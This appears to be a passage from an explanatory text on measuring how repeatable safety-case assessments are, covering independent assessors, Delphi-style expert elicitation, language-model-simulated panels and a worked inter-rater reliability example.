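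This evidence is thin, though, because only two groups took part and they discussed only one hazard. The groups also had extra time to think, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge, and no comparison group spent that time working alone. The study measured closeness to a reference analysis, not agreement between the two groups. It does show that a written method isn't enough, because participants who followed the same steps got between 4 and 20 of 20 fields right when listing possible faults. Participants also asked for more examples to help them rate severity, exposure and controllability.

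In a project, two assessors should hand in their results before they talk to each other. A third person can then settle the differences and record both original results, the final result and the reason for it. Without the originals, nobody can tell later how much the assessors agreed independently. The discussion is also valuable in itself. One practitioner whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed thought the best way to gain confidence in a case was an open discussion between its authors and several reviewers.

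Repeating an assessment can take considerable work. A second team like the one in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* would have added about four person-months. It takes less work to repeat the assessment only for a random sample of items and for the items on which the decision depends.

### Structured expert elicitation

When a step in a safety case needs a probability that no available data can settle, experts can estimate it using the Delphi method. They answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion between the rounds. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, the organisers direct the discussion to the estimates that differ most, and the experts can then revise their figures privately,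 but don't have to change them or reach a consensus.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes discussion among experts as meant to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. In that study, cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to a language model would successfully develop and deploy malware. One expert might estimate the probability for a single attempt, and another for a year of attempts. Once they notice the difference, their estimates can move closer together without either expert changing their mind about the danger.

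Elicitation takes a lot of work. For one ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert had to consider ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability. For each of these 50 combinations, they had to give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, a confidence level, and a written rationale, for a total of 200 numbers plus the rationales.

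Organisers also need a definition of consensus. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, uses a strict one, which requires at least 90 per cent of answers on a five-point scale to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it. But experts in a second round have seen each other's answers. If they all move towards the first median, the spread shrinks whether or not that median was right. To measure repeatability, the organisers would have to run a second panel with no contact with the first.

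Language models make it easier to run more panels. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models play both the experts and the mediator, and because every input is explicit, researchers can repeat an elicitation and change one thing at a time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold against a safety case about cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 50 experts in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The experts answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

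Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times, and the standard deviation between runs was 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the defeater. For example, the defeater that serious attacks may stay undisclosed had an average probability of 69 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. This is fairly good repeatability across runs, but it doesn't show repeatability across assessors, because all 50 experts were the same model and probably shared its blind spots.

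The method also gave more weight to experts whose answers changed least between rounds. An expert who revised an estimate after reading a good argument therefore lost influence, which seems the wrong incentive for a method that relies on experts sharing their reasons.

As a check, the panel estimated probabilities for 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Its forecasts were better calibrated than the site's. But calibration alone is a weak test, because if 35 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 35 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which ones will happen. The panel's forecasts also tended to be wrong more often when the simulated experts disagreed more. This may be a more useful finding, although it just missed the usual level of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

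Even good elicitation may be too imprecise for a safety case. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95 per cent confidence in a small argument with seven independent components requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). That leaves 0.7 percentage points of doubt per component, far less than the 4 to 7 points by which their estimates varied between runs. The variation may be smaller for probabilities close to 100 per cent, but that would need evidence.

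### Tools and proofs

Software can reliably count misses, apply thresholds and check links between requirements and tests. An interviewee in Ferreira and colleagues' study called traceability "an activity that you can redo". Writing and checking such software is worthwhile mainly when the procedure is stable, because every change to the procedure means changing the software. Language models that rate safety cases are different, because rating an argument takes judgement. Yu and colleagues' models agreed on ratings about as often as expected by chance.

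Formal proof suits small, precise parts of an assessment. For the stop sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest describing fog with a single number and proving up to what level the network still classifies each verification picture correctly. In their illustration, the detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5. Two assessors could rerun the proof and would have no reason to disagree about the 0.5. They would still have to decide whether British roads get foggier than that and whether the mathematical fog resembles real fog.

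### Measuring repeatability in a project

An organisation can measure the repeatability of its own assessments without waiting for published experiments. It can pick a random sample of items, such as controls or steps in an argument, and have several assessors independently score every item using the same version of the documents. The variation in scores has three parts: real differences between items, differences in how strict the assessors are, and variation that neither explains.

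Here is a very small example with scores from 0 to 10:

| | Assessor A | Assessor B | Assessor C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Item 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Item 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Item 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 4.25 | 5.25 | 6.25 | 5.25 |

The calculation starts with a mean square for each part, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of values that are free to vary:

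- Items: the squared deviations of the item averages from 5.25 add up to 12.75. Multiplying by three assessors and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of items) gives 12.75.
- Assessors: the squared deviations of their averages add up to 2. Multiplying by four items and dividing by 2 gives 4.
- Remainder: subtracting the item and assessor effects from each score leaves squared deviations of 18 in total. Dividing by 3 × 2 = 6 gives 3.

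The first two mean squares also contain some of the remainder, so we subtract it. The variance between items is (12.75 − 3)/3 = 3.25, the variance between assessors is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25, and the remaining variance is 3. The reliability of a single assessor's score, r, is the share of the total variance that comes from the items:

r = 3.25 / (3.25 + 0.25 + 3) = 0.5

Strictness accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance, so telling assessor C to be harsher would achieve little. Nearly half comes from the remainder, which means the assessors read particular items differently. The remainder comes entirely from items 1, 2 and 3, in equal parts, so the team should clarify the rubric for those three. Having some assessors rescore a few items weeks later, without seeing their old scores, would also show how much of the remainder comes from individual assessors scoring inconsistently.

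Averaging the scores of k assessors leaves the variance between items unchanged and divides the rest by k, if the assessors' errors are independent. The reliability of the average is then:

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.5, two assessors give a reliability of 2 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.67, and four give 4 × 0.5/2.5 = 0.80. The gains shrink quickly, so a fifth assessor adds only 0.03 and it takes nine to reach 0.90.

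Shared errors make these figures too optimistic. Suppose half of the error variance of 3.25 comes from a misleading document that all the assessors read. This half would be counted as real differences between items, giving a reliability of 0.75 and a predicted 0.92 for four assessors. But the real differences account for only 3.25/(3.25 + 1.625 + 1.625/4), or 62 per cent, of the variance in the average of four scores. Adding more assessors can't raise this above 67 per cent.

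Reliability also depends on how much the items in the sample differ. If their variance were 1 instead of 3.25, the same assessors making the same errors would have a reliability of only 0.24. A team should therefore also report the standard deviation of the error, which is 1.8 points here. Four items are far too few for a real study. With 30 items, three assessors and 20 minutes per score, the scoring would take 30 hours of assessor time in total.

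### Does agreement discard useful differences?

Pushing assessors to agree could make assessments worse, because assessors who find different problems are often more useful than those who find the same ones. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) argues that defining consensus as numerical agreement in expert panels can suppress dissent and sideline minority insights.

There is some evidence that what reviewers find depends on their expertise and outlook. In *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015), the people who built, ran and used a service reviewed each other's assurance cases. The review of the development work led to ten revisions, and the review of the operations led to two. The operator found several problems in the developer's evidence, but the users couldn't name any weaknesses in the operator's plans. The researchers attribute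 the difference to expertise. Barrett and colleagues cite a review in which outsiders discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident. Someone involved credited the outsiders' different mindset. Training everyone to look in the same places might have prevented such discoveries.

One reply is that assessors should pool what they find, and use a shared rule only for the decision to accept the system. We can test this with a simple calculation. Suppose one serious hazard is enough to block acceptance, and each assessor finds it independently with the same probability:

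| | Easier hazard | Harder hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor finds it | 40% | 10% |
| At least two of three assessors find it | 35% | 3% |
| At least one of three assessors finds it | 78% | 27% |
| Two single assessors reach different verdicts | 48% | 18% |
| Two teams of three, each pooling its findings, reach different verdicts | 34% | 40% |

The reply is clearly right about pooling. A team that keeps every hazard that any member lists does much better than a single assessor, while a team that keeps only the hazards listed by a majority does worse. Pooling also produces more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate.

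The reply is less successful at separating findings from decisions. For the harder hazard, pooling raises the share of opposite verdicts from 18 to 40 per cent, even though both teams apply the same acceptance rule. Single assessors agree more often only because both usually miss the hazard. An organisation that judged its process by agreement alone would abandon pooling and become less safe. Organisations should therefore also measure detection, for example by planting defects.

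Accepting cases by simple majority vote can dismiss a real flaw that only one reviewer noticed. The *SkillSafetyBench* reviewers had a majority for every case, but in 62 of the 155 cases one reviewer disagreed with the other two. A better rule would keep every serious objection open until somebody answers it with evidence. This gives a single stubborn reviewer a lot of power. In the study of the service, the operator often demanded so much evidence that the developer could barely provide it, and the service's owner had to step in. A project with such a rule therefore needs a named person who can close an objection and must record why.
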